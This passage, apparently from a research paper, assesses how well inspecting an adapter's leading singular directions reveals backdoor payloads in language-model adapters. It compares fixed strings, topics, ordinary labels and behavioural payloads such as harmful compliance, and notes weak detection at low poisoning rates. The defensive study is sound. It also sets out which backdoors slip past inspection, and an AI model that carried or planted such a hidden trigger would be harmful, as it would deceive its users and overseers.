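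Fixed strings with unusual words are the easiest payloads to recognise, because every triggered example pushes the output towards the same few tokens. A recurring topic such as whales is harder, since its words vary between answers, but the J++-lens worked well on it when the poisoned share was large. Common words, or a web address that the tokeniser splits into meaningless fragments, would probably be harder to recognise.

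When the payload is an ordinary answer to the task, finding it in an adapter's leading singular directions does not prove that the adapter has a backdoor. Lelle's backdoor outputs the label for "benign", and the AG News attacks in PADBench output "World". Clean adapters for those tasks have to produce the same labels, so their leading directions could promote them too. An inspector would need other evidence, such as the norms.

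This method is least suited to payloads that change behaviour. A model that complies with harmful requests promotes no standard phrase, and the refusal words it suppresses also appear in models trained to refuse. Criticism of one person is an intermediate case. Its vocabulary is recognisable, but words like "poor" and "failed" would also be normal in an adapter for writing reviews.

Failing to find a payload is weak evidence that an adapter is safe. Lelle's backdoor worked with 4.4 per cent of the training data poisoned, and no study has tested whether these methods can recover a payload at that rate in an adapter that covers every layer.
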